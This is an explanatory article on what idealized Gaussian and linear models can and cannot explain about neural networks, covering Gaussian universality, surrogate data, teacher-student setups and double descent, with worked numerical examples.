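# What idealized Gaussian and linear models can and cannot explain about neural networks

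## What is a stylized Gaussian model, and what is it used to show?

A stylized Gaussian model is a deliberately simple learning system that researchers analyse in place of a real neural network. Its data or noise follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and its learner is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums with nonlinear functions in between, and training adjusts its weights, or parameters, which may number in the billions. In general, no formula gives a neural network's test error (its error on fresh data) from the amount of training data, the noise and the number of features. A stylized Gaussian model often has such a formula, which can be short enough to work through by hand.

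Researchers were assuming Gaussian inputs before modern deep learning. In *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) recount that physicists have studied for more than four decades how many randomly labelled Gaussian points a linear classifier can fit. Statisticians who study high-dimensional data make the same assumption and call it "Gaussian design". Gerace and colleagues also record the usual complaint that real data has structure that independent Gaussian inputs lack.

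### Gaussian distributions in one and many dimensions

A one-dimensional Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean μ, where the bell curve is centred, and its variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. Its density at x is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)). About 68% of draws fall within one standard deviation σ of the mean, and about 95% within two. The function Φ(t) gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, is less than t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.841 and Φ(2) = 0.977.

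An input with d features is a point in d-dimensional space. A Gaussian distribution over such points has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the features, and the other entries are the covariances, which measure how pairs of features vary together. The distribution looks like an ellipsoidal cloud whose axes lie along the eigenvectors of Σ, and the eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. For example, if two features have variances 1 and 2 and covariance 0.6, the eigenvalues are about 2.28 and 0.72, so the cloud has roughly three times as much variance along its long axis as along its short one. When all the eigenvalues equal the same σ², the cloud is spherical.

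Gaussians are convenient partly because they approximate many sums well. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities with finite variance approaches a Gaussian, whatever their individual distributions, as long as no small group of them dominates the sum. For example, the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 2.87% chance of 60 or more heads, measured from 59.5 because the number of heads is a whole number. The exact chance is 2.84%.

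Gaussian distributions also remain Gaussian under projection. A linear model computes w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where w is its vector of weights. If x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then w·x is exactly Gaussian, with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. Two numbers therefore describe the distribution of the model's output, even with a million features. When the features are not Gaussian, the central limit theorem gives some reason to expect w·x to be nearly Gaussian. But the simple form of the theorem assumes independent features, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

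### Linear learners and known teachers

A linear classifier outputs the sign of w·x, so the boundary between its two answers is a flat surface. It is often called a "perceptron" in older literature.

Ridge regression fits a linear model to numerical labels. Given N examples, it chooses the w that minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and λ sets the price of large weights. The eigenvalues show what the penalty does. Along a principal direction in which the training inputs have variance s, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the weight that unpenalized least squares would give. With λ = 0.1, a direction of variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight and a direction of variance 0.01 keeps 9%. The learner relies on directions in which the data varies a lot and largely ignores the rest.

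Theorists use a Gaussian mixture to model data that falls into groups. The model generates each point by picking group c with probability ρ_c, then drawing from a Gaussian with that group's mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. Unlike a single Gaussian, which has only one peak, a mixture can have several.

In the teacher-student setup, a known rule, the teacher, generates the labels, and a learner, the student, sees only the inputs and labels. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) traces this setup to early work on the perceptron. In the version that *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) describes, the teacher is itself a perceptron with a fixed weight vector. It takes inputs whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, adds some noise to their weighted sum, and outputs the sign. The analyst knows the teacher, and can therefore measure the student's success by the overlap between the two weight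 vectors. Without noise, teacher and student disagree only on inputs in the wedge between their decision boundaries. For spherical Gaussian inputs, the wedge contains a fraction arccos(r)/π of the data, where r is the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors. A student with r = 0.9 misclassifies 14% of inputs, and one with r = 0.99 misclassifies 4.5%.

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) generalizes the setup by letting the teacher and student use different features, which are jointly Gaussian with any covariance. The student's features may then lack some of the information that determines the label, as a real model's usually do.

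### Three simplifications that are easy to confuse

The Gaussian assumption is about the inputs, and the linearity assumption is about the learner. Linearity comes in two kinds, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) treats separately.

A model is linear in its inputs if its output is a weighted sum of them. One example is the deep linear network, a neural network without its nonlinear functions, which computes f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x, where each W is a matrix of weights. The smallest case is f(x) = abx, with two parameters a and b. Its graph against x is a straight line, but the output depends on the product of the parameters, so doubling both a and b quadruples it. As a result, gradient descent on a and b follows curved paths that do not occur in ordinary regression.

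A model is linear in its parameters if its output is a weighted sum of fixed features, however complicated those features are. The curve f(x) = w₁x + w₂x² qualifies. So does a linearized network, which replaces a network f(x; θ) with its first-order approximation around some starting parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here the gradient ∇f with respect to the parameters serves as a long vector of features of x that stay fixed during training. The inner products of these feature vectors form the neural tangent kernel. Fitting f_lin is therefore linear regression, although f_lin can be as nonlinear in x as the original network.

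Each of the three properties can hold or fail without the others:

| System | Gaussian data | Linear in inputs | Linear in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on Gaussian inputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Deep linear network on Gaussian inputs | yes | yes | no |
| Ridge regression on a network's features of photographs | no | no | yes |
| Shallow nonlinear network on Gaussian inputs | yes | no | no |

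*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) studies the photographs. It notes that most precise analyses of ridge regression assume Gaussian data, while its own does not. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) covers the last row, with one nonlinear network as teacher and another as student. Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* sorts systems more coarsely, by whether the network and the data are each simple or complex, and calls all of them "toy models" except a complex network on complex data. The first row of the table would count as a simple network on simple data, the group in which Liu places much of machine-learning theory.

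### A worked example

In the simplest useful mixture, each point has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and lies at x = yμ + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions. The classes form two spherical clouds centred at μ and −μ. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) bases its main argument on this mixture, and *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) derives the error of a linear classifier on it.

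The classifier sign(w·x) is right whenever y(w·x) is positive. Substituting for x, and using y² = 1, gives

y(w·x) = w·μ + σy(w·z).

The term w·z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ‖w‖², and a random change of sign leaves its distribution as it was. So y(w·x) is Gaussian with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, and the probability that it exceeds zero is

accuracy = Φ(w·μ / (σ‖w‖)).

Accuracy depends only on the direction of w, because its length cancels. Since w·μ/‖w‖ equals ‖μ‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and μ, the best choice is w = μ, with accuracy Φ(‖μ‖/σ). If the clouds are ellipsoidal with covariance Σ, the denominator becomes √(wᵀΣw) and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

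For example, if d = 100, every coordinate of μ is 0.2, and σ = 1, then ‖μ‖ = 2. A classifier that uses a single feature has accuracy Φ(0.2), or 57.9%. If it weights all 100 features equally, its weight vector points along μ and its accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. If its weight vector is 60 degrees away from μ, its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%.

A learner does not know μ and has to estimate it from n labelled examples. The obvious estimate is the average of yᵢxᵢ, which equals μ plus noise of variance σ²/n in each coordinate. The squared length of that noise is about dσ²/n, so here w·μ is about 4 and ‖w‖ is about √(4 + 100/n). The formula then gives an accuracy of about 92% from 25 examples, 96% from 100 and 97.4% from 400. With 10,000 features and ‖μ‖ still equal to 2, accuracy from 25 examples falls to about 58%, and reaching 96% takes 10,000 examples. For fixed ‖μ‖ and σ, accuracy depends on the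 ratio n/d, so theorists commonly let n and d grow together with their ratio fixed. In that limit random fluctuations average out, and approximate formulas like these become exact.

The example also shows how class structure affects a covariance matrix. Pooling the two clouds without their labels gives data with variance σ² + ‖μ‖² = 5 along μ and variance 1 in each of the 99 perpendicular directions. The covariance matrix therefore has one eigenvalue larger than the rest, and its eigenvector points along the line through the two class means. With enough data, a learner could find that line without labels.

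### Three uses and a common format

Some researchers use a Gaussian model to show that an effect is possible. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in the two-cloud mixture, a classifier that resists small deliberate changes to its inputs can need far more training data than one that is only accurate. They acknowledge that the mixture is much simpler than any image dataset but see this as a strength. They argue that if the gap already appears between two Gaussian clouds, vulnerable neural networks should not be surprising. Their theorem holds for every learning algorithm, so no training method can close the gap within the model, and any richer distribution that can imitate the mixture has the same difficulty. The argument works even if the mixture does not resemble photographs, but it gives no estimate of how large the gap is for them.

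A second use is to propose a mechanism. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data along a straight line, when both axes are suitably scaled. They then constructed a two-cloud Gaussian model that produces the same kind of line. It was meant as a simple system with some of the same behaviour, not a description of real images, and it identified one property, the covariance of the data, whose change could break the line. Such a proposal needs testing on real data, and they tested it by adding noise of two different covariances to real photographs. Other papers use a simple model only to offer an intuition. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) compares code with ordinary language as a medium for solving problems, and treats the paraphrases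 that language permits as extra variation irrelevant to the answer. In its linear model, that variation can only add to the error.

The most demanding use of a stylized Gaussian model is to predict a measured number, because a mismatch counts directly against the theory. Loureiro and colleagues estimate the covariance of a real dataset, use it in a formula derived for Gaussian data to predict how error changes with sample size, and compare the prediction with the measured error. In one of their tests, ridge regression learns to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Wei and colleagues ask which theories can predict test error from the training data alone.

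Many papers pair a finding about networks with a theorem about Gaussians. They often report experiments first, then list the regularities in them, prove similar regularities in a Gaussian model, and finally simulate that model. Miller and colleagues follow this order exactly. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) is a recent example that studies language models whose training data contains a pool of repeated samples. Its linear counterpart has standard Gaussian inputs and a linear teacher. The student runs least squares on only the first m coordinates, so it cannot represent the teacher's whole rule. It trains on n unique samples plus d further samples, each repeated r times. The harm from repetition peaks at an intermediate d, and the peak moves to larger d as m grows, in line with the trend in the language models. Simulation and formula agree to within numerical precision,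 which checks the algebra, but the link to language models rests on the similar shape of the two curves.

Some papers put the Gaussian model in an appendix, with a caveat. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Its appendix uses a linear-Gaussian example to show how strongly a trained model depends on its particular training set. The dependence stays roughly constant while there are few samples relative to the dimension, drops sharply when the number of samples is about equal to the dimension, and then decays as one over the number of samples. The paper describes the connection with neural networks as "limited" and gives tractability as the reason for choosing the model. It offers the example in the hope that a pattern produced by such a simple mechanism may be general.

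Carmon and colleagues instead start with the theory. They prove that, in the two-cloud mixture, unlabelled points can replace most of the labelled points that a robust classifier needs. They then test whether the same holds for neural networks by adding 500,000 unlabelled images to a standard image dataset.

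## When can real data be replaced by Gaussian data without changing the result?

Theorists apply Gaussian formulas to a real dataset by replacing it with a Gaussian surrogate, which is Gaussian data with the mean and covariance estimated from the real data. A surrogate for a set of photographs consists of blurry noise without edges or objects. In some learning problems, a linear model still has almost the same error on the surrogate as on the real data. A problem has Gaussian universality for a quantity, such as test error, if the replacement leaves that quantity unchanged in high dimension.

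### Why means and covariances can be enough

A linear model uses an input x only through the weighted sum w·x, called the score. Its test error is the average loss on fresh data, where the loss compares the score with the label. If two datasets give the same joint distribution of score and label, the model has the same test error on both, even if the inputs look very different.

By the central limit theorem, the score w·x is often nearly Gaussian even when the features are not. A Gaussian surrogate with the same mean μ and covariance Σ then gives almost the same distribution of scores, because a Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean, here w·μ, and its variance, here wᵀΣw. If a teacher with weights u computes the labels from u·x, test error also depends on the covariance uᵀΣw between u·x and the score, but it still depends only on means and covariances.

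So far the argument treats w as fixed in advance, but a learner chooses w by fitting the training data. Training on the surrogate might therefore produce different weights from training on the real data, and the trained weights might point in one of the exceptional directions along which the score is not Gaussian. Theorists have a general method for handling the first problem, as long as they can rule out the second.

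### Swapping data points one at a time

The method goes back to Lindeberg's proof of the central limit theorem. It starts with n real training examples and replaces the first with a Gaussian one, then the second, and so on until all n are Gaussian. If each swap changes the minimum training loss by much less than 1/n, all the swaps together hardly change it.

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, bound the effect of swapping each real example for a Gaussian one by first leaving the example out. They fit the weights to the other n − 1 examples, so these weights are independent of the missing one. Adding the example back raises the minimum by an amount that, to a close approximation, depends only on its label, its score under the leave-one-out weights, and how easily the weights can shift to fit it. How easily they can shift is nearly the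 same for the real example and its Gaussian replacement. The score is a weighted sum whose weights are independent of the example, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian for the real example as well. The average increase is therefore nearly the same for both.

With p features, each swap changes the training loss by order p^(−3/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The number of examples is proportional to p, so the total change is of order p^(−1/2) and vanishes as p grows.

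To extend the result to test error, Hu and Lu add two small terms to the training objective, one proportional to the variance of the score and the other to its covariance with the teacher's sum. The rate at which the minimum changes with each term's coefficient gives the variance and covariance at the solution, which determine the test error. The swapping argument still works with these terms, so the test error is universal too.

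### A theorem for random features

Hu and Lu apply this proof to a two-layer network whose first layer is random and stays fixed. An input g with d standard Gaussian coordinates passes through a random matrix F and a nonlinear activation function σ, which gives p features a = σ(Fᵀg). Training adjusts only the weights on these features. The features are not Gaussian, but their surrogate is

b = μ₀**1** + μ₁Fᵀg + μ₂z,

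where **1** is a vector of ones and z is independent standard Gaussian noise. For a standard Gaussian variable u, the constants are μ₀ = E[σ(u)], μ₁ = E[uσ(u)] and μ₂² = E[σ(u)²] − μ₀² − μ₁². The common activation σ(u) = max(u, 0), called ReLU, has μ₀ = 0.399, μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0.301.

The surrogate is linear in g apart from the noise, so in this setting a network with a nonlinear activation has the same training and test error as a noisy linear model. The nonlinear part of the activation only adds noise.

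The theorem holds in the limit where d, p and the number of examples n go to infinity in fixed ratios. It assumes that the entries of F are Gaussian and independent of the data, and that the labels depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs. The loss must be smooth and convex, and the penalty must be strongly convex, as a ridge penalty is. The activation must be an odd function with bounded derivatives, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU. Hu and Lu expect the result to hold more widely. In their simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, the errors of a ReLU model were already very close to those of its surrogate. For neural networks, the most restrictive assumption is that F is independent of the data, because ordinary training adjusts the first layer to the data.

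### Fitting random labels

Gerace and colleagues prove universality for data with several clusters when the labels are coin flips unrelated to the inputs. No learner can predict such labels on fresh data, so the result concerns only the training loss, which here measures how well a model can fit noise. If the clusters are Gaussian with the same covariance, and the loss stays the same when the score and the label both change sign, then the minimum training loss equals that of a single Gaussian centred at zero with that covariance. The cluster means don't affect this minimum because they carry no information about the labels.

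They also gave random labels to real images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and to small photographs (CIFAR10). After a fixed transformation of the images, such as random features, the measured training losses matched the curves for a single Gaussian. The match held for squared loss and hinge loss, which penalizes only points that are misclassified or too close to the boundary.

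One part of this agreement is weak evidence that Gaussian data can replace the images. For squared loss with a vanishing penalty, Gerace and colleagues derive a training loss of ½(1 − p/n) when the number of examples n exceeds the number of features p, even if the clusters have different covariances. But simple algebra gives the same formula without any Gaussian assumption. If the labels are independent of the inputs and no feature is a linear combination of the others, least squares fits, on average, a fraction p/n of the label variance. The matches for hinge loss and for larger penalties are better evidence.

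In those cases the assumption of equal covariances does matter. Gerace and colleagues built a mixture of two clusters with very different covariances and found that its training loss differed slightly from that of a single Gaussian. They suggest that real images agree with the theory partly because such differences are small and partly because random features make the clusters' covariances similar.

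### Performance, scores and weights

Researchers use "universality" for several different properties. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, distinguish three:

- Performance universality means that a measure such as test error stays the same when a Gaussian surrogate replaces the data.
- Score universality means that the trained model's score on a fresh input has a Gaussian distribution.
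- Minimizer universality means that the trained weights, which vary from one random training set to another, have a Gaussian distribution.

The trained weights can be Gaussian while the score is not. Yaakoubi and colleagues split the weights into their average over training sets, w̄, and a random fluctuation around it. The score of a fresh input x then behaves like

w̄·x + τz,

where z is standard Gaussian noise and τ measures the size of the fluctuation. The fluctuation is spread over so many directions that its contribution is Gaussian even when x is not. The score is therefore Gaussian exactly when w̄·x is. Since w̄ is the part of the weights that every training set tends to produce, it reflects what the model has learned about the task. Universality of the score fails when the task leads the model to a direction in which the data is not Gaussian.

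This description depends on two unproved steps. Yaakoubi and colleagues conjecture that a comparison theorem for Gaussian matrices extends to a broad class of non-Gaussian data. They also assume minimizer universality, and they know of no empirical counterexample to it. Their simulations agree with the resulting formulas.

### How training finds a non-Gaussian direction

Suppose data in 1,000 dimensions forms two equally large clusters, centred at +5 and −5 on the first axis. Within each cluster, every coordinate has standard Gaussian noise. The data as a whole has variance 26 along the first axis (25 from the gap between the clusters and 1 from the noise) and variance 1 along every other axis. The surrogate is a single Gaussian cloud with these variances.

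A random direction of length 1 has a component of about 1/√1000 = 0.032 along the first axis. Projecting the data onto it moves the cluster centres to about +0.16 and −0.16, while the noise still has standard deviation 1. In almost every direction, then, the two humps merge into what looks like one bell curve, and the surrogate gives almost the same distribution.

Along the cluster axis, the centres stay at +5 and −5. The real data has two separate humps, with 0.003% of points within 1 of zero. The Gaussian surrogate peaks at zero and has 15.5% of its points in that range.

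Whether this difference matters depends on the labels. Suppose a teacher takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds noise of standard deviation 1 and outputs the sign as the label. If the weights point in a random direction, even a student with the same weights disagrees with the noisy labels 24.8% of the time, both on the clusters and on the surrogate. If the weights point along the cluster axis, the student's error is 0.02% on the clusters but 6.2% on the surrogate. Points in the clusters lie so far from the boundary that the noise rarely changes their labels, while many of the surrogate's points lie close to it.

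Real tasks often resemble the second case. People label photographs by what they show, and photographs of the same kind of object tend to form clusters. The gap between clusters also gives the data high variance along the axis joining them, and ridge regression favours high-variance directions.

### Labels that follow the clusters

*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) studies how universality depends on the relation between labels and clusters. The data come from a Gaussian mixture, and a teacher labels each point from a weighted sum of its features. Replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian leaves the training and test errors unchanged if three conditions hold: the teacher's weights are uncorrelated with the cluster means, in a sense that also accounts for the covariances; all the clusters have the same covariance; and the loss and the teacher satisfy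 a symmetry condition. Randomly chosen teacher weights meet the first condition.

They then let the teacher's weights correlate with the cluster means. For ridge regression on two spherical clusters, they derive an error that differs from the error for a single spherical Gaussian by an amount proportional to the square of this correlation. With the 500 dimensions and 600 examples used in their simulations, noiseless labels, and cluster centres one standard deviation from the middle, the formula gives an 11% lower error when the teacher points exactly along the cluster axis and a 2.8% lower error when the correlation is 0.5. They conclude that even a small correlation breaks universality, which is strictly true, but a small correlation changes the error very little.

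The Gaussian in that comparison lacks the extra variance that the gap between the clusters creates. A Gaussian with the full covariance includes this variance and gives the right error for ridge regression. At these settings, ridge regression keeps half of the teacher's weight along a direction of variance 1, as it would with unlimited data and a penalty of 1. The missing half adds 1 × (1/2)² = 0.25 to the squared error. The cluster axis has variance 2, so ridge regression keeps two-thirds of the weight there, and the missing third adds 2 × (1/3)² = 0.222, which is 11% less. Pesce and colleagues also found a discrepancy in logistic regression, which fits yes-or-no labels. For such labels, matching the covariance is not enough in general, as the clusters at plus and minus 5 show.

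The tests on real images used labels generated by a random teacher instead of the true labels. When the images were first passed through random features, the training and test errors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 all matched the Gaussian predictions. With raw CIFAR10 pixels, or with an engineered transformation called wavelet scattering, the training error still matched but the test error clearly did not. Only the test error is informative here, because these tests used squared loss with a vanishing penalty, for which the training error again follows from algebra alone.

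Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, use a more flexible surrogate that fits a separate Gaussian to each class. In their model, each input is a linear combination of independent factors. A few factors are informative and have the form ys + e, where y = ±1 is the class, s is the signal strength and e is noise with variance 1. The rest are pure noise. They prove that the surrogate gives the right training and test accuracy if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The uninformative factors can have almost any distribution, because the score averages over them.

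One of their simulations has a single informative factor with s = √2. If its noise e is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the factor is 2.41 or 0.41 for the positive class and −2.41 or −0.41 for the negative class, so its sign always matches the class. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, the factor would have the wrong sign 7.9% of the time. Perfect classification is therefore possible only with the ±1 noise, even though both versions have the same class means and covariances.

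### What squared loss preserves

Squared loss is an important exception because it depends only on averages of products of pairs of variables. The expected squared error of a fixed linear model is

E[(y − w·x)²] = E[y²] − 2w·E[yx] + wᵀE[xxᵀ]w,

and a surrogate that matches the means and covariances of inputs and labels matches every term. Yaakoubi and colleagues use their framework to show that this extends to trained weights. For ridge regression with a linear teacher, test error depends on the inputs only through their mean and covariance, even when the score is not Gaussian.

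They illustrate the exception with 50 training examples and 30 independent features, each of which has a distribution with two peaks. The loss is a mixture,

(1 − η)(w·x − y)² + η|w·x − y|,

with η between 0 and 1. At η = 0, which is pure squared loss, the surrogate predicts the test error correctly although the scores are visibly non-Gaussian. Once η is above 0, the prediction fails. The example is small for a claim about high dimension, and the absolute-value term is not smooth enough for their theorems. It still shows that the same data can be replaceable under one loss and not under another.

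Even when a classifier is trained with squared loss, Gaussian data can give the wrong classification accuracy, which depends on the number of mistakes rather than on squared errors. Mai and Liao prove that a classifier trained with squared loss on their non-Gaussian mixture is statistically equivalent to one trained on the Gaussian surrogate. The two are equally accurate on test data from the mixture, but their accuracy on test data from the surrogate is generally different. Squared loss also prevents the classifier from using any helpful non-Gaussian structure. In an experiment with 800 examples and 200 features, one of them informative with coin-flip noise, logistic loss gave higher accuracy than squared loss, even with the best ridge penalty for squared loss. Logistic loss had no such advantage on the Gaussian version of the data, so a theorist who studied only the surrogate would recommend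 the wrong loss.

The Gaussian surrogate also fails under squared loss when inputs vary a lot in length. A standard Gaussian vector in 1,000 dimensions has an average length of about 31.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The lengths vary much more if each input is multiplied by its own random factor, which is roughly what happens when photographs differ in contrast. Mai and Liao describe an earlier result that the error of ridge regression then depends on the distribution of that factor, which the covariance does not capture.

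Yaakoubi and colleagues also tested a surrogate on MNIST with its real labels, training a linear classifier to separate the digits 3 and 6 from 4 and 7. The classifier's scores were clearly non-Gaussian, and its performance differed substantially from that of a classifier trained on the surrogate. Their formula, which keeps the non-Gaussian part of the score, closely matched the measured performance. Gerace and colleagues and Pesce and colleagues had found good agreement on MNIST images, but they used random labels or random teachers and passed the images through random features. A surrogate's success on a dataset with artificial labels is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the same dataset with real labels.

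### Failure with Gaussian inputs

The surrogate can fail even when the original inputs are exactly Gaussian. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies random features when the numbers of features and examples grow like d², where d is the input dimension. Hu and Lu's theorem covers only growth like d. With about d examples, a learner cannot estimate the roughly d²/2 coefficients of a general quadratic function, so the quadratic part of the features acts as noise. The learner can begin to use that part once it has about d² examples.

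A quadratic function looks approximately Gaussian when it combines small contributions from many directions, because the central limit theorem applies. One that depends on a single direction u is proportional to (u·x)² − 1, which is strongly skewed. Scaled to variance 1, it never falls below −0.71, whereas a standard Gaussian variable falls below that value 24% of the time.

In simulations with d = 50 and 1,250 examples, Wen and colleagues compared labels given by a polynomial of a single direction with labels given by a polynomial with random coefficients spread over all directions. Both kinds have the same Gaussian surrogate, so Gaussian theory predicts the same error for both. The prediction was right for the spread-out polynomial under every loss they tried. For the single-direction polynomial, it was right only when both training and testing used squared loss, and it failed when training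 used hinge loss or testing counted mistakes.

Their correction is a partly Gaussian surrogate that keeps the direction u·x and its square and replaces the rest of the features with Gaussian variables. Wen and colleagues prove that this "conditional Gaussian equivalent" gives the right training and test errors for random features at this scale, for a broad class of losses and labels. The standard mathematical tools still work because only a few components are non-Gaussian. But the theorist has to know which directions determine the labels, and for real images nobody knows them in advance.

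All these results concern fixed features. But in *Gaussian Universality in Neural Network Dynamics with Generalized Structured Input Distributions*, Bae and Jeong (2024) trained both layers of a network with two hidden units and 1,000 inputs generated from 500 hidden variables. When the hidden variables came from widely spread Gaussian mixtures, the course of training departed from the Gaussian prediction. When Bae and Jeong first rescaled each hidden variable to mean 0 and variance 1, the two converged. Much of the discrepancy therefore came from comparing the data with a Gaussian that had the wrong mean and variance. The labels came from a random teacher, so the experiment did not test the harder case in which the labels depend on the clusters.

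### A checklist for using a Gaussian surrogate

The swap is well justified when all of these conditions hold:

- The model is linear in features that were fixed independently of the training data. Trained hidden layers need separate evidence, since networks come to rely more on non-Gaussian statistics as training proceeds.
- The numbers of features and examples are both large, and they grow with the input dimension in the way the theorem assumes.
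- The surrogate matches the full covariance, including the variance between clusters and the covariance between features and labels. If the classes form separate clusters, each class needs its own Gaussian.
- Inputs do not vary much in overall length once their features have been put on a common scale.
- Either training and evaluation both use squared error, or the trained model's scores are Gaussian. A histogram of scores on fresh data, plotted separately for each class if each has its own Gaussian, is a direct check.
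- The theorem or test concerns the quantity of interest and uses the real labels. Agreement on training loss does not establish agreement on test error, and agreement on squared error does not establish agreement on accuracy.

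## How well do linear models predict the test error of real networks?

With fixed features and squared loss, a linear model's test error often depends on the inputs only through their means and covariances, so formulas derived for Gaussian inputs may also hold for real data. Some reproduce the shape of error curves measured on neural networks, and others accurately predict the error of regression on features taken from a network. The formulas are much less accurate for the network itself, whose features change during training.

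### Double descent in linear regression

Suppose each input x has p independent standard Gaussian features, and a teacher with weights u labels it with u·x plus noise of variance σ². A student fits n examples by least squares, without a penalty. If p is less than n, a single weight vector fits best. If p is greater than n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and the student takes the shortest one, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero.

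Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula for the average test error. On top of the unavoidable σ², the error is

σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1,

‖u‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1,

and it is infinite for the three values of p in between. The σ² terms are the variance, which comes from fitting noise. The ‖u‖² term is the bias, which comes from the part of the teacher's rule that the student misses. For n = 100, the formula gives:

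| Features p | Variance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02σ² | 0 |
| 90 | 10σ² | 0 |
| 98 | 98σ² | 0 |
| 102 | 100σ² | 0.02‖u‖² |
| 200 | 1.01σ² | 0.5‖u‖² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 0.9‖u‖² |

The variance explodes near p = n because the training inputs then barely vary along some direction. Least squares divides by that tiny variation to find the direction's weight, so a little label noise produces a huge weight. With many more features than examples, the student can spread the noise thinly over all the features, and the variance falls again. Researchers call it "double descent" when the test error falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit its training data, then falls again. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the peak to before deep learning, in theoretical work by Opper and colleagues on linear classifiers and in Duin's experiments on real data.

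A modeller usually varies p by including more or fewer of the available features. The missing features act as extra noise, because the student cannot predict what they contribute. In this model, very large students have the lowest test error only when the modeller does not know which features matter. In an example from Belkin and colleagues, the teacher uses 100 features, with ‖u‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, and the student has 40 examples. If the student's features are a random subset, its test error (now including σ²) is 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20, 25.7 with 38 and 0.67 with all 100. If the squared weights instead fall as 1/j² and the student adds the features in that order, its error drops to 0.12 with 14 features and is still 0.67 with all 100.

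### Double descent in neural networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same curve in several kinds of network. In one experiment they trained ResNets, a family of image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 photographs after replacing 15% of the labels with wrong ones. As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose to a peak at the width where they could barely fit the training set, and fell again. Test error had a similar peak for transformers, the architecture behind language models, when they were trained to translate.

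The linear model also accounts for some details of real networks' test error. In the model, missing features act like label noise, so test error can peak even when every label is correct. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes rather than CIFAR-10's 10, ResNets had a peak without added label noise, and *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports one for another set of convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the ResNets had only a plateau. The formula also implies that more training data can increase test error. For a student with 100 features, the variance rises from 1.02σ² after 50 examples to 98σ² after 98. Nakkiran and colleagues found transformers that did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

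However, the formula does not predict the height or position of a network's peak. In linear regression, the peak is infinitely high and lies at p = n. In a network, its position depends on the training procedure as well as the number of parameters. For example, training on randomly altered copies of the images moves the peak towards larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure a model's complexity by the largest number of examples that its training procedure can fit almost perfectly, and they find the peak where this number is close to n. But finding that number requires training the network. Nakkiran and colleagues consider the mechanism behind the peak in deep networks an open question, although they expect it to resemble the linear one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that the linear formula leaves out feature learning and the structure of real inputs.

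The forum post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* offers a guess about why real networks resemble linear models, but does not test it. If each weight update mainly affects a small group of similar inputs, and both the data and the correct answer are nearly linear within that group, then learning consists partly of many small linear regressions.

### Tuned penalties and early stopping

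A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak in the linear model's test error. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that with isotropic Gaussian inputs, a linear teacher and the best penalty, more data never increases the average test error. The best penalty is λ = pσ²/(n‖u‖²), which grows with label noise and shrinks with more data. In the paper's example, p = 500, σ² = 0.25 and ‖u‖ = 1. Excluding the unavoidable σ², the error of plain least squares is 0.75 with 250 examples, infinite with 500 and 0.25 with 1,000. With the best penalty, the errors are about 0.64, 0.39 and 0.18.

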